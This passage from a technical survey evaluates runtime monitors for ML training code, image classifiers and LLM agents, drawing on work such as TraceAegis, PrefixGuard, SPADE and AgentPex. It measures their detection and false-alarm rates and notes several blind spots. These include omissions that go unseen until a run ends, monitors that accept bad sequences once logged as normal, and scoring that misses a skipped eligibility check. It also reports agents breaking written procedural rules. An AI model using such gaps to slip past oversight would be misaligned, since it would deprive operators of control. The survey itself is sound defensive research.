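Six example programs can yield about 3,000 rules. If 2% of them failed on a correct program, they would raise 60 false alarms. Jiang and colleagues cut the set to about 100 rules by concentrating on important functions that are less well tested or likely to change. At the same 2% failure rate, 100 rules would still raise an average of two false alarms per correct program. If the rules failed independently, 87% of correct programs would trigger at least one false alarm, though overlapping failures would lower that share.

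The reduction keeps the slowdown from monitoring small. With 100 randomly chosen rules, realistic training jobs typically ran less than 2% slower, according to the technical report, though the slides give a limit of 11%. However, the reduction relies on a person's judgement about which functions matter, and the shop would need someone to make the same judgement about its refund rules.

### References from outside the training code

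TrainCheck relies on its example programs for evidence of what training should do. This is reasonable for official tutorials, which many people have run and corrected. But an example can share a bug with the program TrainCheck is checking.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plumbline* that when a framework first supports a new model, all its example programs use the same new code, so comparing them can miss a fault in that code. Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, compares each part of training with an outside reference, such as the model's official files or an independent implementation. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that trained stably and passed the checks on the run as a whole.

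Wen and colleagues didn't test TrainCheck on these problems, but some of them would probably satisfy its rules:

- In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some weights received eight times their correct gradient because the program added it up across eight GPUs twice. All copies got the same wrong gradient, so the BLOOM rule would hold.
- With one memory-saving setting, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same. The rule that `step` changes the weights would still hold, because a hash changes when even one number does.
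- The training data for GLM-5.3-Flash left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model didn't learn to stop. Every function could still run in the right order.

The last problem came to light because Plumbline compares the training data with the official format.

Rounding errors make it difficult to check a training run against an outside reference. TrainCheck mostly avoids this difficulty because two copies of the same weights should be identical, whereas two implementations of the same calculation usually differ slightly. In *TTrace*, a separate project, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compare training on several GPUs with a trusted version on one GPU. They explain that a fixed tolerance doesn't work because rounding errors grow from layer to layer and different parts of a model use different number formats.

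TTrace therefore runs the trusted version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of a rounding error. The difference between these runs gives a tolerance for each tensor. The method detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a popular training framework. One of the known bugs took 4,000 iterations to move the loss by 3%, whereas TTrace needs only one iteration to collect its traces. Wen and colleagues cite a later version of the work as nnTrace.

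Plumbline sets its tolerance in a similar way. For the gradients g of each part of the model, it calculates the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g_ref comes from the reference and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. It measures two kinds of noise, the difference between repeated runs and the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the reference. The check fails if s is more than four times the larger of the two. In runs without known defects, s stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise. In steps that had a known defect and failed, it was at least 4.35 times the noise.

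Every failed step is above 4 by definition, so the 4.35 gives no information about defects too small to fail the check. The 3.44 is close enough to the limit that new models or hardware could produce false alarms.

### Looking below the random outputs

Training involves a lot of chance, including in the initial weights and the order of examples. Jiang and colleagues at first expected TrainCheck to need probabilistic rules, but later concluded that "non-determinism is an artifact of checking at too high of a level." The loss varies from run to run, but in any run, the optimizer should change the weights and the copies of a layer should agree. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, a March 2026 talk by Jiang and Huang, still uses these two rules as its examples. TTrace and Plumbline show that the claim about non-determinism works well for copies and events, but less well for comparisons between different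 calculations.

A deployed model also has such a level in the software that runs it. For example, the served weights should be identical to the approved ones. Plumbline tests part of this by training for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged, and comparing the exported model with the original bit by bit. For the refund agent, the prompt should always contain the current returns policy, and the amount that reaches the payment system should equal the amount in the agent's tool call. These rules don't depend on how the agent words its replies, so a miner could find them and a monitor could enforce them without allowing for randomness.

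A low-level rule can detect when a training program fails to update the weights, because some piece of code is not doing what it was meant to do. But if the agent returns the wrong one of two tablets, every layer of the network may have computed exactly what its weights prescribe, so a monitor can recognise the mistake only by comparing the tool call with what the customer asked for.

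## Experiments on neural network classifiers

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Here a run is one prediction, a fault is an incorrect prediction, and a false alarm is an alarm on a correct prediction.

Suppose the shop uses a classifier to sort photos of returned items into "intact" and "damaged". The classifier correctly labels an undamaged tablet photographed under purple light "intact", but it gives the same label to a tablet with a hairline crack in an ordinary photo. A monitor that compares new runs with old ones will probably flag the correct answer on the purple photo and miss the wrong answer on the cracked tablet. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, treat novelty detection, which looks for inputs from classes that the network never learned, as a separate problem from failure prediction, which looks for wrong answers on familiar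 kinds of input.

Researchers have derived checkable rules from a model's inputs, its internal values during a run, and its weights. The tests often don't make clear which of the two problems a monitor solves.

### Linear constraints on noisy inputs

Daikon's template y = ax + b requires an exact fit, which real measurements rarely give. Consider three records that Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) use in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*:

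| x | y | x − y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

The first two records determine the line y = 0.6x + 0.5, but the third does not lie on it. The second record violates "x is less than y". Daikon would therefore miss the obvious pattern that x and y stay close together.

A conformance constraint instead limits a linear combination of the columns to within four standard deviations of its mean. For the records above, the ranges are −1.2 to 5.2 for x, −1.6 to 5.6 for y, and −0.8 to 0.8 for x − y. A new record with x = 0 and y = 4 is within the first two ranges, but its difference of −4 is outside the third.

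The method finds good combinations with a variant of principal component analysis, which splits a table into uncorrelated directions and measures how much the data vary along each. Fariha and colleagues give the most weight to the directions with the least variation, because a combination that hardly varies has the tightest limits, whereas analysts usually keep the directions with the most. The method calculates about as many combinations as there are columns, so it doesn't have to filter a million candidates. It can also derive separate constraints for each value of a category, such as each month, much as Daikon splits its samples to find preconditions.

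The wide limits reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, 200 independent ranges fitted to the smallest and largest of 1,000 values raised an alarm on 33% of normal runs. With limits at four standard deviations, the rate would be about 1.3% if the values followed a bell curve, and higher for skewed values such as refund amounts.

The constraints are harder to read than Daikon's rules, however. From flight records, the method derived

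0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance ≈ 0

This formula combines two sensible rules, that the duration is the arrival time minus the departure time and that a flight takes about 0.12 minutes per mile. A reviewer would struggle to recognise either rule in it.

Fariha and colleagues used these records to test whether violations predict errors. They trained a linear regression to predict delays, using only daytime flights. Arrival time minus departure time minus duration is close to 0 for these flights, but it is −1,438 minutes for a flight that leaves at 22:30 and lands at 06:10, because the records don't include the arrival date.

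| New flights | Average violation score | Average error of the predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 0.02% | 18.9 minutes |
| Overnight | 27.7% | 80.5 minutes |
| Mixture | 8.9% | 38.6 minutes |

The constraints clearly detected the unfamiliar flights, but the third row adds no evidence, since both its figures are what one would expect from a mixture with 32% overnight flights.

The same problem affects a test of a classifier that identified people from motion sensor data. The training data covered lying, sitting and standing, and Fariha and colleagues gradually mixed walking and running into the new data. The correlation between average violation and loss of accuracy was 0.99. Both averages rise in proportion to the share of unfamiliar data, so the correlation would be close to 1 even if violations did not predict which individual answers were wrong. A plot of 1,000 individual flights,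 in which every flight with a high violation score also had a large prediction error, is better evidence.

A violation here means that the input is what Fariha and colleagues call unsafe, because two functions that agree on all the training data disagree on it. For example, a model trained on daytime flights can use either the arrival time or the departure time plus the duration and get the same answer. On overnight flights the two give different answers, and nobody knows which one the model learned. The prediction may still be right, for example if the model ignores both.

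The constraints don't depend on the model, so a good and a bad model with the same training data would trigger the same alarms. An operator can therefore use the constraints without access to the model. But they can't flag an ordinary input that the model gets wrong, such as a daytime flight with an unexpected delay. The experiments on prediction errors also used linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks.

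### Ranges and patterns inside the network

A monitor can judge a particular network by its neurons' activations. An activation is the number a neuron computes from the numbers in the previous layer. Layers near the output tend to respond to general features of an image rather than single pixels, so monitoring them avoids meaningless rules about pixels.

Henzinger and colleagues record the range of each neuron in such a layer, separately for each class. In their two-neuron example, the training inputs of one class give values from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The two ranges form a box. If the network assigns a new input to this class but the second neuron's value is 0.45, the monitor replaces the answer with "do not know". This check is the same as Daikon's range template with the predicted class as a precondition.

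One large box can include combinations of values that never occurred together, so the method groups similar training inputs and draws a smaller box around each group. Smaller boxes catch more unfamiliar inputs but also cause more false alarms. For a monitor that watches 40 independent neurons and a class with 5,000 training images, the range formula predicts that one box would reject about 1.6% of new images from that class. With five boxes of 1,000 images each, and each new image required to fit its own group's box, the rate rises to about 7.7%. The real rate is probably higher, because the network's weights were fitted to the training images and it may respond differently to new ones.

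The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records only whether each neuron is on (above 0) or off. For each class, it stores the on-off patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. It raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than γ neurons. For example, with three neurons and the stored pattern 001, the monitor accepts only 001 when γ = 0, but also accepts 101, 011 and 000 when γ = 1.

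They tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of new images. The rates below follow from the shares they report:

| γ | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 69% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 16% | 32% |

An unfamiliar pattern is therefore evidence of a wrong answer. At γ = 0, a flagged answer was nine times as likely to be wrong as the average answer. But most flagged answers were right, and widening the stored set to reduce false alarms lost most of the detections.

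The trade-off looked better for stop signs. Increasing γ from 0 to 3 reduced the share of flagged images from 32.9% to 4.6%, and most of the misclassified images flagged at first were still flagged. However, the percentages fit a sample of only 240 images, in which the number of flagged misclassifications fell from eight to six. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing γ on labelled validation images, and the published rates also come from validation images, so a new set would give a fairer estimate for the chosen γ.

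They say one advantage over statistical detectors is a "sure guarantee" that any pattern the monitor reports as unseen is absent from the stored set. This is true, but it guarantees only that the pattern is new. They also suggest that frequent unseen patterns can alert developers to a distribution shift, which is a more natural use of the guarantee.

The monitor in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) divides each neuron's values into several intervals instead of just on and off. A variant allows for small differences between a new input and a training input. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes monitors that compare bits directly instead of using Cheng and colleagues' compact decision diagrams, which become impractical beyond a few hundred neurons.

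*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) improves on the original box monitor, which checks one layer and only accepts or rejects an input. The new monitor checks several layers and counts how many bounds an input violates, using the box that it fits best. An operator can calibrate this count in the same way as a count of violated invariants. For image networks, the monitor records how often each feature detector is active across the image, along with its lowest and highest values, instead of recording every neuron. This makes it less sensitive to an object shifting sideways.

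Yahiaoui and colleagues report strong results on several benchmarks that test whether a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. Henzinger and colleagues likewise focus on classes absent from training. A network that has learned only the digits 0 and 1 can't correctly classify a 7, so in such a test the network misclassifies every unfamiliar input. A high score therefore doesn't show that the monitor would flag a 1 that the network mistakes for a 0.

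### Rules that imply an answer

Prophecy, a tool by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, looks for conditions on neurons that lead to a chosen output. One of its simple rules could be "if neuron 2 is on and neuron 0 is off, the network answers 1". The method dates from 2019, and the 2025 version automates most of it:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations in one layer.
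2. Label each run with the property of interest, such as the predicted class or whether the answer was right.
3. Train a decision tree to predict this label from the activations. Each branch of the tree compares one neuron with a threshold.
4. Turn every path that ends in a group with a single label into a rule.

The support of a rule is the number of training inputs that satisfy it. As with Daikon's invariants, no training input violates these rules, because the tool discards mixed groups. For MNIST, one rule for the digit 2 had a support of 917. If this rule had been chosen in advance, the rule of three would put its violation rate below about 0.3%. The rate on new images was 5.3%. The bound did not apply because tree learning had selected the rule to fit the training images, and the network had also trained on them.

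Some of Prophecy's rules can be proved, unlike the other mined rules. The tool passes the rule to Marabou, a program that searches for an input that satisfies the conditions but makes the network give a different answer. If Marabou proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for all inputs in the region, including untested ones. The region is limited to the range of pixel and neuron values in the supporting images.

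Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 at a layer with ten neurons, apparently the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and caps eight of the other nine scores at lower values, so the proof does little more than confirm that the network chooses the digit with the highest score. The rule for the digit 2 concerns an earlier layer and is more informative, but Marabou ruled out only six of the nine other digits before it ran out of time. When a proof fails, Prophecy tries again on a smaller region, if necessary one that contains only one example.

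Even a complete proof shows only which label the network will output. If a badly written 3 satisfies the conditions for 5, the network will classify it as a 5. No solver can prove that the image shows a 5, because nobody has a formula that defines which images do.

For monitoring, Prophecy can directly mine rules that predict whether an answer is right or wrong. Each layer then votes on a new run, and a tie counts as "uncertain". On new images, one MNIST rule for wrong answers caught 30% of the network's errors, and 80% of its alarms were correct. This is failure prediction and requires labelled examples of the network's mistakes.

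The method worked much less well on CLIP, a larger model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 images of cars and trucks, 97 of which CLIP had classified wrongly. The main rule for right answers did not distinguish them from wrong ones. The reported percentages fit a test set of 100 right and 49 wrong answers, of which 69 and 34 satisfied the rule, or 69% of each group. Gopinath and colleagues still write that the rules show potential. With so many neurons and so few images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that fit the training examples by chance.

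### Conditions computed from the weights

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, which derives its conditions using Edsger Dijkstra's idea of the weakest precondition instead of mining them from traces. The weakest precondition is the least that must be true before a step for a given result to hold afterwards. For example, if a program adds 3 to x and the result must be at least 10, x must be at least 7 beforehand.

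DeepInfer starts with a condition on the network's output, such as a score of at least 0.95, and works backwards through the layers to a limit for each input. This needs no recorded runs, so the limits can't overfit a small trace, but they reflect only what the network computes. DeepInfer uses a validation set only to count how often inputs normally violate the limits, with that count as the threshold for new data.

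DeepInfer works backward through a network with least-squares solutions, and the input limits this gives are neither necessary nor sufficient for the output condition. Suppose a layer adds two inputs and the sum must be at least 10. A least-squares solution would split the requirement evenly and give "both inputs are at least 5". This rule isn't necessary, because the pair 9 and 3 breaks it although its sum is 12. If the layer subtracts the second input instead, the same calculation gives limits of 5 and −5. These aren't sufficient, because the pair 5 and 0 satisfies both although its difference is only 5.

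Ahmed and colleagues tested 29 networks on four tables of data about diabetes patients, house prices, bank customers and loan applicants. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for an earlier tool, SelfChecker. (The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct.)

In the DeepInfer results, "positive" means a correct prediction. A recall of 0.98 therefore means that DeepInfer accepted 98% of the correct predictions, but it also accepted most of the wrong ones. One diabetes network made 34 wrong predictions, and DeepInfer flagged one of them. Its F1 score for this network was 0.87, about the same as for a monitor that never raises an alarm. For one of the loan networks, DeepInfer accepted all 200 predictions and scored 0.99, because 198 of them were correct.

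Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violations and the number of wrong answers across the networks. But the test sets ranged from 153 to 2,116 records, and larger sets naturally contain more of both.

The comparison also put SelfChecker at a disadvantage, because it was designed for image networks with many layers. It crashed on five of the bank networks and flagged nothing or everything on many others. It learns from training runs which activations are typical of each class in each layer, and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers indicate a different class from the network's final answer. This is closer to failure prediction than a box monitor is, because the layers can disagree even on a familiar image.

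### Replicating the monitors

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of DeepInfer and SelfChecker and added Prophecy to the comparison. They reproduced SelfChecker's results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, SelfChecker flagged 64% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. For DeepInfer, they matched the verdict counts only on the diabetes and house price networks and could not reliably reproduce the recall figures.

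They conclude that DeepInfer performed best on average, but their tables for DeepInfer and Prophecy appear to contain an error. For one bank network, the DeepInfer table implies 648 wrong answers, whereas the paper elsewhere gives 202. Swapping the columns for true and false positives resolves the contradiction, both for the bank networks and for CIFAR-10. With this correction, the results are very different:

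| Tool and data | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker, CIFAR-10 | 64% | 3% |
| Prophecy, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1% |
| Prophecy, CIFAR-10, balanced training data | 73% | 19% |
| DeepInfer, CIFAR-10 | 76% | 49% |
| Prophecy, ten bank networks | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInfer, ten bank networks | 49% | 47% |

(The ten bank networks are those with an accuracy of about 80%. The other two were right only half the time.)

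On the bank data, DeepInfer was barely better than flagging answers at random. Prophecy did better than chance, and on CIFAR-10 it improved greatly once its training data contained as many wrong answers as right ones. An operator who wants to mine rules for failures therefore needs to collect enough failures first, which is hard when the model is accurate.

SelfChecker has the best trade-off in the table, but its figures come from a network that was wrong on 20% of the images. In that test, 84% of its alarms were real. If the network were wrong on 1% of the images and SelfChecker's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only 18% of its alarms would be real. SelfChecker was also slow, taking about 23 minutes to check 10,000 small images.

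None of these figures measures performance after a distribution shift. Pinconschi and colleagues point out that monitors built from training data apply mainly to new inputs from the same distribution. If customers start sending photos from a new type of camera, SelfChecker's densities and Prophecy's thresholds may no longer fit the new inputs.

### Recent tests on natural errors

*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) confirms that a detector of unfamiliar inputs can be poor at finding mistakes. It tests monitors on CIFAR-10 images that a network naturally gets wrong. It measures them by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random wrong answer a more suspicious score than a random right one. Established methods usually spot unfamiliar inputs well, but here they scored only about 50% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. The paper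 explains that the network's right and wrong answers come from the same kind of images, so a monitor has no difference in data source to detect.

The paper's own method analyses how activations change through the network, much as one would analyse a sound signal. It averaged 79%, but the scores varied widely. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting values scored 96%, 91% and 50%.

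Shifts can also make a failure monitor raise more false alarms. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares the same two kinds of signal, but in models that control robots rather than in classifiers. Its monitor learns from the outcomes of earlier robot tasks and keeps updating after deployment. Averaged over each set of tasks, its false alarm rate was 8% to 9%. In the hardest cases, when two conditions changed at once, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%, higher than the 14% to 28% of a fixed monitor.

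The failure monitor's AUROC was 7 percentage points higher than that of a novelty score on one set of tasks and 6 points lower on another. On the second set, the sum of the two scores did better than the failure monitor but not better than the novelty score alone.

For the shop's photo classifier, the two signals also require different responses. If a photo is unlike anything in the training data, the shop can ask the customer for another one. The hairline crack in an ordinary photo probably wouldn't trigger a novelty alarm, but people doing random checks could find such mistakes and provide the labels that a failure monitor needs.

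## Experiments on language model pipelines and agents

Rules for a refund agent can be mined from its behaviour in past runs, or taken from developers' edits to its prompt or the written instructions it is supposed to follow. The last two sources record what someone wanted, so they don't turn whatever the agent usually does into a requirement, but they cover only what someone thought to write down.

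### Stable sequences of tool calls

The closest relative of Daikon for agents comes from Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*. Their software needs only the agent's tool calls with inputs and results, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can log. One of their two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, asks which departments suit them, and fetches a checklist from each department. The mining works as follows:

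1. **Rank the tools.** TraceAegis gives each tool a level according to how early it appears in normal traces. Tools that appear in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level.
2. **Split the traces.** A run that fetches two checklists becomes two "execution units", each with the keyword lookup, the recommendation and one checklist.
3. **Summarise the conditions.** A language model states what led to each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar statements into "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
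4. **Check new runs.** A run raises an alarm if it contains a unit that never occurred in the traces. Otherwise, a language model judges whether the unit's conditions match the stored ones.

The second step prevents many false alarms. With 18 departments, a patient with two complaints can produce 306 ordered pairs of checklists, and most will be missing from any modest set of traces. After splitting, there are only 18 units to learn. The third step is more lenient than Daikon because the language model keeps conditions that appear in most instances and ignores outliers.

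The second test agent handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent, Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs contain a sequence that never appears in normal runs, such as a search for sensitive files. The others follow a sequence also found in normal runs, but for the wrong reason, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

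Liu and colleagues give precision and recall but no false alarm rate. Their accuracy figures imply 300 normal test runs, from which the last column follows:

| Agent | Language model in TraceAegis | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 96% | 3% |
| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 93% | 36% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| Purchasing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 86% | 1% |

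On the same clinic traces, the false alarm rate depends heavily on which language model summarises and compares the conditions. It depends just as heavily on the splitting, without which the rate for DeepSeek-V3 rises from 3% to 49%.

The mined rules also improved on asking DeepSeek-V3 to judge the runs unaided. On the clinic data, recall rose from 78% to 96% and false alarms fell from 5% to 3%. On the purchasing data, recall rose from 76% to 93%, but false alarms also rose, from 4% to 7%, so part of that gain may come from the detector flagging runs more readily.

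The high precision depends on a test set in which half the runs are abnormal. If one run in 1,000 were abnormal, fewer than 3% of the alarms from the best clinic detector would be real. Both agents also follow fixed workflows, which suits the method. In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, but Liu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for the company's normal runs.

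TraceAegis, like any miner, turns an error that the agent always makes into a rule. New traces can add relationships between tools but never remove them, so if an unwanted sequence gets into the normal traces, TraceAegis will keep accepting it.

### State models and risk estimates

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026) mines a model of the agent's states instead of a list of rules. A program records variables at each tool call, such as the number of files written, and builds a decision tree that predicts the agent's next tool from these variables. Each leaf of the tree becomes a state. No one has to label the runs as good or bad, because the log already shows which tool came next.

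The program then counts transitions. If the agent called tool a in state s 50 times and ended up in state s′ 45 times, the estimated probability is

P(s, a, s′) = 45/50 = 0.9

A model checker (software that calculates what a formal model can do) uses these probabilities to find the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure that any way of choosing tools could achieve. If the lowest probability of failure is 30%, no choice of tools can reduce the risk below 30% in the model. But these bounds are calculated as if the estimated probabilities were exact, even if an estimate rests on two observations. A developer also has to define success and failure, for example by defining success as "the tests passed and the agent saved the change".

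To detect anomalies, the program multiplies the probabilities of a run's transitions and raises an alarm if the product is unusually low. Longer runs have lower products, so it compares runs after the same number of steps. Because the estimates aren't smoothed, a single new transition gives a run a probability of zero, even if the transition is harmless.

The formula can also miss a serious fault, because it measures how unusual a tool's result is but not how unusual the choice of tool was. If the refund agent skipped the eligibility check once in 10,000 runs and the refund went through, the estimated probability of that result, given a refund call without a check, would be 1/1. Skipping the check again with the same result would not lower the run's score.

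The evidence for TriCEGAR is thin. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 runs of random file operations and 1,000 with inserted anomalies. They detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual ratio of reads to writes, but the ratio checks raised many false alarms. They give no rates, and they haven't yet implemented the step for refining states that are too coarse.

### Learning from labelled failures

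*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate, after each step, the probability that a run will fail within the next H steps. Training requires a success or failure label for each run, but not for each step. The network learns signs of failure, so this is supervised prediction rather than invariant mining. *PrefixGuard* sets the alarm threshold by conformal calibration on the highest risk score from each successful run, with a target false alarm rate of 10%.

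They compared PrefixGuard with older detectors that learn only from successful runs, as a miner would. These are the results on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, with airline, retail and telecom tasks:

| Detector | Training runs | Failed runs caught | False alarm rate | Average warning, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard, H = 3 | labelled | 99.7% | 12.3% | 17% |
| PrefixGuard, unlimited H | labelled | 88% | 10.8% | 55% |
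| PCA | successful only | 100% | 8.7% | 8% |
| DeepLog | successful only | 56% | 12.0% | 8% |
| LogBERT | successful only | 11% | 9.7% | 8% |

PCA checks whether the counts of different tool calls occur in their usual combinations, much like the conformance constraints for classifiers. It caught every failed run here and on two other benchmarks, but typically only a step or two before the run ended. Perhaps the logs of failed runs end in a recognisable way. On web browsing tasks, it caught only 41% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 11%.

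PrefixGuard's main advantage is therefore that it warns earlier. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of tasks, since every task in the test set also appears in the training data, and the network can learn which ones usually fail. Huang and colleagues point out that its performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured.

PrefixGuard's false alarm rate on τ²-Bench exceeded the 10% target for every value of H and every training run. But all the tests used the same split of successful runs, with 718 for calibration and 718 for testing, so one slightly unlucky split could explain most of the excess.

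A person can't read the network, so Huang and colleagues also derive a state diagram from it, with 5 to 32 states on average. The diagrams kept about 91% of the network's score for ranking risky moments, but they were much worse at raising alarms. On one benchmark with H = 3, the network caught 74% of failed runs and the diagrams caught 39%. When many successful runs reach the riskiest state, no threshold can separate those runs from the failures, and some diagrams never raised an alarm.

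### Assertions from prompt edits

Developers who notice a fault during testing often add an instruction to the prompt to prevent it. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these edits as evidence of what developers want. In its example, a pipeline writes film recommendations. When a developer adds "not exceeding 100 words" to the prompt, GPT-4 writes a Python function that counts the words. For an instruction not to mention the user's ethnicity, the function can call a language model to check the recommendation.

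This produces too many assertions, and some are wrong. For the instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, for example, GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the reply for phrases such as "unrelated". SPADE therefore uses outputs labelled good or bad to look for the smallest subset of assertions that catches at least a share α of the bad outputs and flags at most a share τ of the good ones.

Take three assertions about the refund agent's replies, tested on five bad replies (b1 to b5) and eight good ones (g1 to g8):

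| Assertion | Bad replies caught | Good replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A: the reply has at most 100 words | b1, b2, b3 | g1, g2 |
| B: the reply names the item | b3, b4 | g3 |
| C: the reply states the refund amount | b4, b5 | g1 |

Let x_A be 1 if SPADE selects assertion A and 0 if not, and likewise for B and C. With α = 80% and τ = 25%, the task is to minimise x_A + x_B + x_C within both limits. No single assertion catches four bad replies, so SPADE needs at least two:

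| Selection | Bad replies caught | Good replies flagged | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 8 | no |
| A and C | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | yes |
| B and C | 3 of 5 | 2 of 8 | no |
| A, B and C | 5 of 5 | 3 of 8 | no |

SPADE selects A and C, which work well together because they flag the same good reply. A filter that tested each assertion separately would keep all three, since none flags more than 25% of the good replies, but together they flag 37.5%. For dozens of assertions, an integer programming solver does this search, which took about a second or less in the experiments.

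A small sample can also make SPADE discard a useful assertion. In the example, assertion A alone would be enough if α were 60%, and nothing would check the refund amount. A second version of SPADE therefore adds a penalty for each discarded assertion that the selected ones don't imply. It uses GPT-4 to list which assertions imply others, and 82% of the listed implications were correct.

Shankar and colleagues tested this version on nine pipelines with about 75 labelled examples each, using α = 60% and τ = 25%. The baseline kept every assertion that met the 25% limit on its own. In a pipeline that suggests outfits, the baseline kept 67 assertions, which together flagged 88% of the good outputs and 97% of the bad ones. SPADE kept 40, which flagged 22% of the good outputs and 62% of the bad ones.

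Averaged over the nine pipelines, the share of good outputs flagged fell from 32% to 10%, the share of bad outputs caught fell from nearly 100% to 93%, and the share of candidate assertions kept fell from 56% to 42%. Shankar and colleagues report 21% fewer false failures and 14% fewer assertions, but both figures are percentage points. In relative terms, false failures fell by about two thirds.

These rates come from the same examples that SPADE used to select the assertions, so they are too optimistic for new outputs. Some pipelines had only 19 to 27 good examples. Even for an assertion chosen in advance, no false alarms on 27 good examples is compatible with a false alarm rate of 10%.

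Users also ran a public app with SPADE's assertion generator more than 2,000 times on their own prompts. The app didn't include the selection step. Users clicked the download button in only 48 runs, although they could also copy the code. These runs are therefore evidence of interest in automatic assertions, but not of how well the assertions work.

### Rules from written instructions

The main alternative to mining is to extract the rules from the agent's own instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that does this with a language model. AgentPex reads the system prompt and tool descriptions, and lists explicit rules about replies, the order of steps, forbidden sequences and tool arguments. For an airline agent, it found 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. It also predicts a plan for each task. Language model judges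 then check each finished run against the rules and the plan.

In one run, a customer named Sophia has seven flight reservations and wants to cancel the duplicates. The agent finds two conflicting bookings and cancels them, and τ²-Bench gives the run a perfect score. AgentPex reports three kinds of violation:

- Four times, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the prompt forbids.
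- It remarked that the new itinerary "makes more sense", although the prompt forbids subjective comments.
- It didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

The third violation differs from the others because the extra lookup comes from the plan that a language model predicted. If the airline never asked for the lookup, the rule is spurious, like one that a miner infers from a coincidence.

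Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 runs of three models on τ²-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score in 58 runs, and 48 of those (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Whether these are false alarms depends on what the operator wants. The agent did break written instructions, but few operators would want an alarm every time the agent writes a sentence alongside a tool call. Sharma and colleagues warn of alert fatigue and suggest separating mandatory rules from advice.

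In a manual check of a sample of AgentPex's output, all 13 violations were real, but with so few checked, up to a fifth of its reports could still be wrong. Nine of ten extracted rules were fully faithful to the prompt, and the tenth had lost a condition. A lost condition can cause many false alarms. For example, if the prompt says "Refunds go to the original payment method or to a gift card on file" and the extracted rule omits the gift card, valid refunds to gift cards would be reported as violations.

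A run's score for following the rules about replies was only a moderate predictor of failure. A failed run scored worse than a successful one 68% of the time. Some failures, such as a wrong entry in the database, don't show in the conversation.

Checking one run took 139 seconds and cost about two cents. A shop with 1,000 refunds a day could afford $19 to check them all overnight, but it couldn't make every customer wait more than two minutes for a refund.

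Checking a rule written in a formal language is fast enough to do before each call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic, which can express rules such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". Its software can block a forbidden call immediately, but it can't tell that a citation is missing until the run ends. Any monitor has this limit with omissions, which were the main kind of failure that remained in the tests by Uddin and colleagues.

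Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks with a fixed procedure. The software blocked a call that broke a rule and gave a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Five of the seven models followed the procedure better with this setting, and accuracy rose by about two percentage points on average. The other two, both strong models, followed it slightly less well. Stopping a run after three violations of the same rule was the worst setting for four models, because they had no chance to recover.

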